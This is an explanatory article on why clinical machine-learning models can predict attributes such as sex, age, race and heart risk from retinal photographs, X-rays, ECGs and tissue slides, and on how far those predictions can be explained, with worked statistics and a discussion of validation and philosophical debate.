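# Unexpected predictions in clinical machine-learning models and how far they can be explained

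## What makes a prediction unexpected, and why it puzzles clinicians

Machine-learning models can predict facts about patients from medical images in which doctors see no sign of those facts. The best-known example uses photographs of the retina. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could then estimate new patients' age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from the photograph alone. Their estimates of sex were close to perfect, although experts had not thought that a retina showed a person's sex.

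An unexpected prediction is an accurate prediction of a patient attribute that experts did not think anyone could read from that kind of image or signal. Because the definition depends on what experts believed beforehand, some predictions are more unexpected than others. *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (Peng, 2018), Google's announcement of a study of retinal images, points out that doctors can usually tell the retina of someone with severe high blood pressure from a normal one. The study's new result was a blood pressure estimate for everyone, including people with normal pressure, with an average error of about 11 mmHg.

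A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye. It shows the retina, its blood vessels, and the optic disc, the pale patch where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Clinics routinely use these photographs to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. The photographs also let doctors see blood vessels without a needle or a scalpel, so it made sense to look for signs of heart risk in them. High blood pressure and cholesterol deposits both leave marks in the eye that an ophthalmologist can recognize.

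### How a network learns, and how to read its scores

A neural network for images is a long chain of arithmetic that turns pixel values into an output, such as an estimated age. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, 22 million of them in the retinal network, which are set at random before training. The computer runs a photograph through the chain, compares the output with the known answer for that patient (the label), and adjusts the numbers to slightly reduce the error on that photograph. It repeats this for each photograph in the training set. Because a network of this size can memorise its training images, developers set aside some labelled images to decide when to stop training, and they test the result on patients who played no part in the training.

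Developers choose the images, the label and the network's general design, but they don't specify which part of the picture matters. The network learns the features during training, so developers can build an accurate model without being able to name the sign it relies on.

The usual score for a yes-or-no attribute is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the attribute than to a random patient who lacks it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The retinal model reached 0.71 for smoking, which means it ranks the smoker higher in 71% of random pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker. Peng describes this as telling a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's "71% of the time", which is right for such pairs but easy to misread as the share of patients the model classifies correctly.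 About 10% of the patients in the test smoked, so a rule that calls everybody a non-smoker would be right for about 90% of them but have an AUC of 0.5.

For a quantity such as age, studies report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error, and R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Suppose a model predicts ages of 52, 60 and 68 for three patients aged 50, 60 and 70. Its errors are 2, 0 and 2 years, so its mean absolute error is 1.3 years. Predicting the average age, 60, for every patient would give a mean absolute error of 6.7 years. R² compares the sums of the squared errors, which are 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 for the model and 100 + 0 + 100 = 200 for the average, so R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96.

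A prediction error can seem small until it is compared with the error from predicting the average for every patient. Poplin and colleagues report that their model predicted HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, "within 1.39%", but using the average gave an error of 1.67%. The R² was 0.09, so the model could extract very little about blood sugar from the photograph.

### Predicting an attribute, encoding it and using it

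Reports of unexpected predictions often conflate three situations that require different evidence. In the simplest, researchers deliberately train a model to predict something that experts thought was invisible. In the retinal study, for example, Poplin's team trained networks on labels for age, sex, smoking, body mass index, blood pressure and HbA1c, then trained a further model on records of who went on to have a major cardiac event within five years. It was surprising that this worked, but people often wrongly retell the study as if a network built to find eye disease had discovered heart risk by accident.

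The finding that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray has been misread in the same way. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a review article, describes it as "a capability neither programmed nor anticipated by developers". Researchers trained the models to predict race by supplying it as the label, although nobody wrote a rule for identifying it.

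A model trained for one task can also encode another attribute. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a backbone, which is a stack of layers that turns the image into a list of numbers called the representation, and a final prediction layer that weighs those numbers to produce the output. To test whether the representation contains information about race, researchers freeze the backbone and replace the final layer with a new one trained on race labels. If the new layer predicts race well, the model encodes race.

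In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained without demographic labels. The new layer predicted female sex with an AUC of 0.92 and Black race with an AUC of 0.78. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports similar demographic encoding in disease models for the retina and skin.

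A model can encode an attribute without using it, where "using" means that the model's output for its own task would change if the encoded attribute changed. Glocker's team illustrate this with coloured shapes. In a numerical version, suppose the representation holds two values, x and y, for each picture, and that colour depends on whether x + y is large and shape on whether x − y is large. Both tasks need both values, so a new final layer will read shape perfectly from a network trained only on colour, even though shape makes no difference to the colour output. Because a model must encode any attribute it uses, Glocker and colleagues compare the frozen-backbone test to a diagnostic test that catches every true case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

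What a model encodes about a patient and what its predictions use can differ widely in practice. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each of 24 attributes, they subtracted from the model's representation whatever a linear formula could predict from that attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier for findings such as an enlarged heart and measured how far its AUC fell.

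| Attribute | Encoding (AUC) | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the attribute the models encoded best, but removing it barely reduced their performance. Removing heart failure, which they encoded less well, reduced performance the most of all 24 attributes. However, the method removes only linear traces of an attribute, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. The retrained classifier may also have compensated by using correlated features. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that models rely heavily on every attribute they encode strongly, but less reason to conclude that a particular hospital's model ignores sex.

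Press coverage tends to ignore the distinction between a model's ability to predict race and its use of that ability. Vice's *Doctors Are Very Worried About Medical AI That Predicts Race* says that models that can predict race also "appear to make use of this capability" to produce unequal outcomes. That may be true of some models, but the ability to predict race is not, on its own, evidence for it.

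### Why this puzzles clinicians

A clinician reading an image reasons from named signs. An ophthalmologist who suspects long-standing high blood pressure, for example, looks for hypertensive retinopathy, a sign whose link to the disease was established independently of any one patient. She can point to where she sees it, and a colleague can look there and disagree. If the image is too blurred to show the vessels, both know to distrust the reading.

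An unexpected prediction gives the doctor a number but nothing to point to as the reason for it. The researchers who studied race in X-rays, quoted by Vice, "could not identify any specific image based covariates" that would account for their models' accuracy.

Clinicians also can't rely on a colleague to check such a prediction. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. When a model reports fluid around a lung, a radiologist can look at the X-ray and overrule it, but she would have little basis for overruling its prediction of race.

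Researchers know the models predict sex and age accurately because they can check the predictions against patients' files, but nobody needs a photograph to find out either one. A prediction of five-year heart attack risk can't be checked for five years. An error rate over thousands of patients also doesn't identify the particular photograph on which the model has failed, and no one can recognize a spoiled photograph without knowing which features the model relies on.

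The problem gets worse if a diagnostic model relies on such an attribute without anyone noticing. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* points out that because people cannot recognise race in the images, they cannot tell from looking at them that a system is discriminating.

### The model question and the world question

"How does it do that?" contains two questions. The model question asks which features of the input change the model's output. The world question asks why those features go with the predicted attribute, in patients or in the data. Showing that a model's smoking score rises as the vessels in the photograph get narrower would answer the model question, but it would leave open whether smoking narrows the vessels, whether the smokers in the data were older, or whether they went to clinics with a different camera. *Scientific Inference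 With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar distinction between auditing a model and learning about a phenomenon, and argues that current interpretation methods conflate the two.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2020), the philosopher Emily Sullivan blames link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon, when people fail to understand the phenomenon through a neural network. She thinks these people tend to wrongly blame opacity, the fact that nobody can follow the network's workings.

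Her opening case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which has no neural network. The model puts two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moves any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but for years the model explained only how segregation could arise from mild preferences, because nobody had evidence that real people moved house for that reason. Surveys in the early 1990s provided a little evidence that they did.

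Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. The first classifies moles as cancerous or healthy, and dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from hospital records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests to her that it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when given five pictures of each. Its developers presented it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, though many of the features it tracked reflected grooming and pose. The models provide less understanding from the first to the third, although they are equally opaque, so she concludes that the difference comes from how well evidence links a model to what it predicts. She adds that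 if we knew only a model's inputs and outputs, we would understand very little with it.

In her view, the trouble with predicting sex from the retina is that we have no independent knowledge of how men's and women's retinas differ. We would not gain that knowledge by reading all 22 million numbers in the network.

The best reply to Sullivan is that her comparison holds opacity fixed and varies the link, so it can show that the link matters but not that opacity doesn't. Her critics add that the two are hard to separate, because collecting evidence for a link requires knowing what is supposed to link to what. If nobody can say whether a model's output for sex depends on the vessels, the optic disc or the framing of the picture, nobody knows which anatomical study to run, and the model may be relying on an artefact that disappears at the next hospital. Schelling chose his few rules himself,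 whereas the network's rules came from training, and no one can write them down in a form that people can reason with.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan (2022) concedes that knowing which features matter to a model helps to reduce link uncertainty. She maintains that we generally know enough about those features for actual models. This is plausible for moles, since a dermatologist can list the candidate features, but it looks wrong for unexpected predictions, where the relevant feature is what we don't know. Her central claim, that a complete answer to the model question would leave the world question open, still stands.

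Jensen (2026) raises a different objection in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. She argues that machine-learning models already have empirical grounding, and that the obstacle to understanding is ignorance of the causal mechanism behind the dependencies they find, which she calls mechanism uncertainty. Her view fits the retinal case rather well, since accuracy on thousands of new patients is already evidence that something in the photographs is associated with sex.

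A case that Sullivan discusses shows why a doctor should care about the mechanism behind a prediction. A highly accurate model of the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low in the data because hospitals already had treatment plans for them. A doctor who treated such patients less because of the low score would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

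## Prediction studies: what models infer that experts cannot see

The retinal study used photographs from two different groups of people. UK Biobank, a research project, recruited 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69 across the UK and photographed the retinas of 67,725 of them, all with one model of camera. EyePACS, an American service, screens people with diabetes for eye disease at over 300 clinics, which use several makes of camera. Poplin and colleagues trained their networks on about 1.8 million photographs from 48,101 UK Biobank volunteers and 236,234 EyePACS patients, then tested the networks on 12,026 other volunteers and 999 other patients.

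The journal version, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), describes the UK Biobank group as predominantly Caucasian and the EyePACS group as predominantly Hispanic. Most of the EyePACS patients had diabetes, and their average HbA1c was 8.2%, well above normal. Only UK Biobank had recorded body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and smoking status, and only EyePACS had recorded HbA1c, so the team could test predictions of age, sex and ethnicity in both groups but each of the other factors in only one.

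| Attribute | Test group | Model's average error | Error from guessing the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age | EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| BMI | UK Biobank | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
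| HbA1c | EyePACS | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both groups. For ethnicity, kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS.

The model more than halved the error for age, but cut it by 22% for systolic pressure and by only 9% for BMI. The age results also show why it helps to report both error and R². The model's errors in years were slightly larger in EyePACS than in UK Biobank, but its R² was higher because the ages of EyePACS patients vary more.

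The model's estimates of systolic blood pressure rose with patients' actual pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so it underestimated the highest pressures. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to do this when a photograph is ambiguous, because a guess near the middle of the plausible values has the smallest expected error.

Poplin's team took the agreement between their two test groups as a sign that the predictions would hold elsewhere. It is a weak sign because both groups came from the same sources as the training photographs. Testing on held-out patients from the same source is called internal validation. The team reported no external validation, which tests a model on patients from a source that contributed nothing to the training. External validation is a harder test because the cameras, the patients and the record-keeping can all change at once.

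The accuracy figures also apply only to usable photographs. Prenner (2021) repeated the UK Biobank part of the study in a master's thesis, *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs*, and notes that the original team dropped 12% of the volunteers because their photographs were too poor. Prenner raised the R² for age to 0.81 by enhancing the contrast and combining the predictions for both eyes. Prenner also tried to predict HbA1c and total cholesterol, because UK Biobank had released its blood results by then, but the R² values were only 0.06 and 0.02, respectively. Two attempts to predict blood sugar from retinal photographs, one mostly in people with diabetes and one mostly in people without it, have therefore had almost no success.

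### How much the photograph adds to a heart-risk estimate

Poplin's team also trained a network to predict major cardiac events within five years. They had only 631 events to work with, because only UK Biobank had recorded them and its volunteers were fairly healthy. The text of the paper lists 150 of these events in the test group, but the table note lists 105. On either count, about 1% of the test patients had an event, and roughly 500 events remained for training.

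| Information used to rank patients by risk | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Smoking status | 0.55 (0.52–0.59) |
| Sex | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) |
| BMI | 0.62 (0.56–0.67) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| Age | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| Photograph | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| The five ordinary factors together | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) |
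| Photograph and SCORE | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| Photograph and the five factors | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) |

The photograph predicted better than any single factor. But a doctor who can photograph a patient's eye can also ask the patient's age and measure blood pressure, so the useful comparison is between all five factors with and without the photograph. Adding the photograph raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73, which means about one more pair of patients in every 100 was ranked correctly. Adding the photograph to SCORE left the AUC unchanged to two decimal places.

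This is roughly what one would expect if the network got much of its 0.70 by estimating age and blood pressure from the retina. The table can't prove that, because there were so few events that the intervals are compatible with the photograph adding either nothing or a modest amount. All ten scores come from the same patients, so comparing two of them properly requires an interval for the difference between them, which the paper doesn't give. Poplin and colleagues acknowledge the wide intervals and ask for larger datasets. Lily Peng, a co-author, was similarly cautious in Healio's *CV risk factors visible in retinal images* (2018), saying that "a lot of scientific work remains".

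The photograph could help when a patient's records are incomplete, even if it adds little to complete ones, but this argument is weaker than it seems. Poplin and colleagues cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because their cholesterol hadn't been measured. However, the five ordinary factors in the table don't include cholesterol either, and they did as well as SCORE.

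### How far the retinal findings extend

Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020) searched much more widely in *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs*, training 47 networks to predict 47 biomarkers, including blood counts, blood fats, muscle mass and measures of liver, thyroid and kidney function. Their 236,257 photographs came from two health-screening centres in South Korea, one study in Beijing, three in Singapore, and UK Biobank.

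Rim and colleagues found that the networks failed for 37 of the 47 measurements, with an R² of 0.14 or less in every external test. Some of the successful predictions were new. On held-out patients from the training source, R² was 0.52 for muscle mass, 0.42 for height and 0.38 for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. External results were weaker, with an R² of 0.33 for muscle mass in the only outside group with that measurement and between 0.01 and 0.26 for creatinine.

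UK Biobank, the only European group, gave the worst external results. Prenner lists them beside the internal ones:

| Attribute | Internal test | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Age (R²) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells (R²) | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Haemoglobin (R²) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Height (R²) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Systolic blood pressure (R²) | 0.31 | 0.16 |
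| BMI (R²) | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Networks trained on UK Biobank reached an R² of 0.74 and 0.81 for age on the same kind of photograph, well above the 0.51 that Rim's networks reached, so a lack of information in the British photographs can't explain the whole drop. Much of what Rim's networks had learned didn't carry over, whether because of the camera, the ancestry of the volunteers or something else. Rim and colleagues limit their conclusion to populations "with a similar ethnic background".

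Some of the successful predictions may also not be independent of each other. Men have more muscle than women on average, so a network that can tell the sexes apart can use that to predict muscle mass. Suppose that half the patients are men and that the average man has more muscle than the average woman by two standard deviations, measured within each sex. Each sex's average is then one standard deviation from the overall average, so the variance between the sexes equals the variance within them, and sex alone would account for half of the total variation. An R² of 0.52 for muscle mass is therefore impressive only if it is much higher than the R² from sex alone.

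A newer model of retinal age shows how much accuracy can depend on which outside group is tested. According to HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging*, its developers used 50,595 photographs of adults without disease and got an average error of 2.78 years in internal validation. In two outside groups, the error was 3.39 years (135 eyes) and 8.63 years (4,992 eyes). For comparison, guessing the average age gave errors of 7.06 and 8.48 years in Poplin's two groups, although this baseline error would be larger in a group with a wider spread of ages.

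Other retinal predictions may have fairly ordinary explanations. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, a review, describes a model that identified patients on particular drugs, such as ACE inhibitors, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82. Doctors prescribe ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure, which changes the retina, so the model may have recognised the condition rather than any effect of the drug. The review also covers a model for anaemia, which had an AUC of 0.74 from the photograph alone and 0.88 once its developers added the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and blood pressure.

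### Risk factors for Alzheimer's disease

Leem, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida extended the method to lifestyle and social circumstances in *Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Risk Factors from Retinal Images via Deep Learning*. They used 62,876 UK Biobank retinal photographs of 44,501 people to predict 12 factors linked to Alzheimer's. Six were categories (sex, smoking, sleeplessness, economic status, alcohol use and depression) and six were quantities (age, age at leaving education, BMI, HbA1c, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure).

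The AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, and the R² values from −0.03 to 0.76. An R² below zero means that the model did worse than guessing the average for everyone, so at least one of the 12 predictions failed, and at least one other barely beat chance. The University of Florida's press release, *Retinal photographs can help predict Alzheimer’s disease risk factors* (2026), omits these ranges and says that the model "accurately predicted" traits including sex, blood pressure, smoking, alcohol use and "even insomnia".

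The release also suggests that photographs could be a more objective source than patients' own reports of smoking and drinking, which are unreliable. But studies such as UK Biobank collect this information by questionnaire, so a network trained on their data learns from the same unreliable reports. When its prediction contradicts a patient's answer that she doesn't smoke, the accuracy figures can't show which is correct.

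The Florida team also compared people who later developed Alzheimer's disease, on average 8.55 years after the photograph, with similar people who did not. Several of the team's heat-map scores differed between the groups. A difference between group averages is much weaker than a forecast for one person. Eyes On Eyecare (2026) also notes that the team designed the model to predict risk factors, not to diagnose the disease. Leem and colleagues developed and validated the model within UK Biobank, so its performance in other populations is unknown.

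### Age and sex from electrocardiograms

Similar results exist for signals that aren't pictures. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and the standard version produces 12 traces. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) developed their networks on ten-second recordings from 499,727 patients of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and tested them on recordings from another 275,056.

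The network classified sex correctly in 90.4% of patients, with an AUC of 0.97. For age, the average error was 6.9 years and the R² was 0.7. Cardiologists already knew that age and sex affect the ECG, so the surprise was the network's accuracy. To see whether a familiar measurement could explain it, the team tested five separately on another 35,000 people. The best was QRS duration, the time that the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers, with an AUC of 0.683. Attia and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a complex combination of factors. That is plausible, but they give no score for the five measurements together, which would have been a stronger comparison.

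The network was also wrong more often when its scores were uncertain. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the team excluded the 10% of recordings with the most uncertain scores, and to 96.8% when they excluded 20%. A doctor can't check these predictions by eye, but could decline to act on the uncertain ones.

Attia's team then examined the network's age errors in 100 patients whose recordings spanned at least two decades. Patients whose ECG age exceeded their real age by more than seven years had more heart disease and high blood pressure. One man had several heart attacks, and his ECG age was well above his real age. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old donor, and the estimate dropped to 50. Cases like his suggest that the network detects something about the condition of the heart. However, 100 patients is a small sample, and people who have had ECGs for 20 years are probably sicker than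 average.

All of Attia's patients came from one hospital group, had a clinical reason for the test and were tested on one make of machine. Other researchers have since tested comparable models on outside data. In *Oral Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*, Daehoon Kim, Oh-Seok Kwon and colleagues report correlations between predicted and real age of 0.83, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.53 in four datasets. The squares of these correlations, which range from 0.69 down to 0.28, are the highest R² that a straight-line correction of the predictions could give. The lowest correlation comes from UK Biobank, probably partly because its age range is narrow. Their model for predicting sex held up better, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.89 on data from the UK and Brazil.

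*Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* covers 29,408 normal ECGs from people aged between one day and 21 years. The model's AUC for classifying sex was 0.65 to 0.82 in children up to 12 and about 0.95 from 13 onwards. The ECG differences between the sexes therefore seem to develop largely around puberty. This fits Attia's suggestion that sex hormones are involved, but differences in body size or build could also explain it.

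### Sex, age and race in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, stained to make the cells visible under a microscope. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million stained slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. A neural network already trained on pathology images converted each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. A second network learned which tiles to weigh most heavily when predicting the patient's sex, age group or self-reported race.

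The team did this separately for 25 organs, leaving out sex for organs such as the prostate and uterus. Age had six groups and race had five, so their AUCs are averages over each group against all the others.

| Attribute | Average AUC across organs | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | Stomach, 0.970 | Pancreas, 0.594 |
| Age group | 0.733 | Breast, 0.882 | Pancreas, 0.545 |
| Race | 0.662 | Skin, 0.793 | Pancreas, 0.526 |

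Microscopists described sex differences in the nuclei of nerve cells and white blood cells more than 70 years ago, so it is not entirely surprising that tissue differs by sex. The new finding is that many tissues contain information about sex, in amounts that vary widely. Models can predict a patient's sex from a stomach slide almost as reliably as from an image of the retina, but very poorly from a pancreas slide.

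A network could infer a patient's age, race or sex partly from the diagnosis. To check this, Chen and colleagues sorted cases into clusters by the text of their diagnoses. Patients aged 20 to 34 made up 10.2% of the breast cases but 30.3% of a cluster of fibroadenomas, which are benign lumps, so recognising a fibroadenoma would help a network predict age. When AUC was measured within each cluster, it fell by an average of 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex, which suggests that broad diagnosis explains only a small part of the result.

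The researchers also retrained the networks on groups of patients with similar diagnoses, and the average AUC for sex fell from 0.828 to 0.697. Nearly all of this drop came from the change in training method, since training on groups formed without regard to diagnosis gave 0.702.

Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, which makes it less likely that the networks' predictions depended on which laboratory prepared a slide. Chen and colleagues had no patients from outside the health system, so they could not test whether the results hold elsewhere.

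### What accuracy on new patients can establish

An AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex in 12,026 new people is far too high to be due to chance, so the photographs in that dataset must contain information about sex, even if nobody understands how the network works.

The argument depends on the test patients being absent from the training data. An ECG can identify a person, so Attia's team used only one recording per patient. For sex and race, Chen's team put each patient's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. For age, they split the data by case because a patient's age changes between visits. The same person could therefore appear in both sets, so the team's age results may be somewhat too high.

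Failures are harder to interpret. An R² near zero for cholesterol might mean that the retina contains no trace of it, or that the network needed more photographs or a better design. Repeated failures by different teams make the first explanation more likely but don't prove it.

A model's success in predicting race from a skin slide doesn't show which feature it uses. Chen and colleagues searched the literature for features that might reveal race in these slides. The candidates include pigment in the outer layer of the skin, the part of the body the sample came from, its exposure to the sun, and differences in which patients doctors choose to biopsy. Any of these could produce the same AUC, whether the model is detecting a property of the tissue, such as pigment, or an effect of medical practice, such as the choice of whom to biopsy.

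External validation helps rule out some explanations for a model's accuracy, because a quirk of one hospital's camera is unlikely to improve predictions at another. It does much less to rule out a confounder such as age, which is associated with both disease and changes in the body wherever the patients come from.

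## Theory: how training produces such predictions

A network can predict an attribute accurately without relying on any sign a person could see. Training strengthens features that lower the error, whether or not anyone has a name for them. Hundreds of differences, each too small to notice, can add up to a reliable prediction.

The rule for adjusting the final prediction layer uses only labels, current predictions and feature values, with no medical knowledge. Suppose a network is learning to recognise smokers from photographs of the retina. For each patient, let y be the label (1 for a smoker, 0 for a non-smoker), p the network's current estimate of the probability that the patient smokes, and x the value of one feature. The standard method changes the weight on that feature by a small constant times (y − p) × x. At the start of training, p might be 0.5 for everybody. If half of the patients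 smoke, and the feature averages 0.1 in smokers and −0.1 in non-smokers, then (y − p) × x averages 0.05 and the weight grows. If the feature has the same average in both groups, the product averages zero and the weight stays roughly the same. The calculation is the same whether the feature is a narrowed artery or a smudge on the lens at one clinic.

Training also uses the same error to adjust the earlier layers, so the network learns new features as well as adjusting the weight it gives to existing ones.

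### How weak features add up

Suppose that some feature of the retina is slightly higher in men than in women, by 0.2 standard deviations measured within each sex, and that it follows a bell curve in both. Take a random man and a random woman and subtract her value from his. Over many such pairs, the differences form a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two unrelated people add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which gives

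AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the separation between the groups in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d = 0.2 the AUC is 0.56. An ophthalmologist who used this feature to pick out the man would be right in 56 pairs out of 100, when guessing would give her 50, so she would probably never notice that it was any use.

A large dataset reveals such a difference easily. With 50 men and 50 women, the random error in the measured difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the difference. With 20,000 of each, the error is 0.01.

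Suppose the retina has 100 features like this, all independent within each sex, and the network adds them up. The average totals for men and women differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20. The variance of the total is 100, so its standard deviation is 10. The separation is therefore 20 / 10 = 2.0, and the AUC is 0.92.

This result depends heavily on the features being independent. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total gains 9,900 covariance terms of 0.1 each. It rises from 100 to 1,090, and the standard deviation rises to 33. The separation falls to 0.61 and the AUC to 0.67. Adding more features of the same kind then barely helps, because they mostly repeat the same random variation.

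| Features added together | Correlation between them | Separation (d) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Correlation can also help a network that subtracts features instead of adding them. Suppose the width of a vessel in the photograph differs by 0.2 standard deviations between the sexes and the size of another structure doesn't differ, but the two have a correlation of 0.9 because both depend on how much the camera magnifies the eye. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the magnification. The difference between the sexes is still 0.2, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to √(2 − 1.8) = 0.45, so the separation rises from 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations and the AUC from 0.56 to 0.62. The second structure doesn't predict sex on its own, so testing candidate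 measurements one at a time, as Attia's team did with five from the ECG, can miss part of what a network relies on.

The AUC of 0.97 for sex in the retinal study corresponds to a separation of about 2.7. About 177 independent features with a separation of 0.2 each would produce that result, as would seven with a separation of 1.0 each. The AUC is the same either way, so it can't show whether the retina contains a few clear sex differences that nobody had looked for or many faint ones. If there are many faint ones, the model question has no short answer. Real features vary in strength and correlation, so the calculation shows only that a strong prediction need not depend on any visible sign.

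### Four routes from an attribute to the image

Training treats all predictive features alike, but they can be correlated with an attribute for very different reasons. The attribute may affect the body, or it may be correlated with another attribute that accounts for the feature. Staff may take images differently for patients with the attribute, or the way patients or labels entered the dataset may create the correlation.

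Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors can easily miss because it often comes and goes, may affect the retina. *Atrial fibrillation and retinal imaging-based oculomics* (Huemer, Stuart and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, examined whether people with the condition have different retinas from people without it. The researchers used software to take 15 retinal measurements, rather than training a network to predict the condition. Ten were of the vessels and optic disc in fundus photographs, and five were of the thickness of retinal layers in optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that uses light to show the retina in cross-section. The data came from 39,539 UK Biobank volunteers and 50,651 people in AlzEye, a dataset that links the eye records of Moorfields patients to their hospital admissions.

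In both AlzEye and UK Biobank, the retinal layer that contains the ganglion cells and their connections was thinner in people with atrial fibrillation. Ganglion cells carry signals from the retina to the brain. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, high blood pressure and diabetes, the difference was 1.96 micrometres in AlzEye and 1.19 in UK Biobank. Six other measurements, including some of blood vessels, also differed in AlzEye, but none of these differences clearly reappeared in UK Biobank.

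Among volunteers without the condition, the thickness of this layer had a standard deviation of 6.3 micrometres, so a difference of 1.19 micrometres is 0.19 standard deviations. (The paper reports 23% of a standard deviation, which implies a smaller standard deviation than the one in its table.) The difference is almost the same size as that of the weak feature in the worked example, and on its own it would give an AUC of about 0.55. That is too low to diagnose atrial fibrillation, but training would still give the feature some weight.

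Huemer and colleagues suggest that the thinning results from small strokes. They cite a study in which 5.5% of patients with atrial fibrillation had new areas of dead brain tissue within two years, mostly without symptoms. When a stroke damages the brain's visual pathway, the ganglion cells that feed into it can also degenerate. The layer also needs a lot of energy, so a poor blood supply could harm it directly. The team had no brain scans to test either idea.

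The timing is a problem for this explanation. Among 39,013 volunteers with no diagnosis at the time of the scan, 838 developed atrial fibrillation, on average about four years later. Each standard deviation of thinning was associated with a 27% higher rate of developing it (95% confidence interval 5% to 54%). Strokes caused by atrial fibrillation could explain this thinning only if these people already had undetected episodes, which is quite possible because the condition can come and go. But blood vessel disease that harms both the heart and the retina would produce the same pattern, and in that case atrial fibrillation would not be the cause of the thinning.

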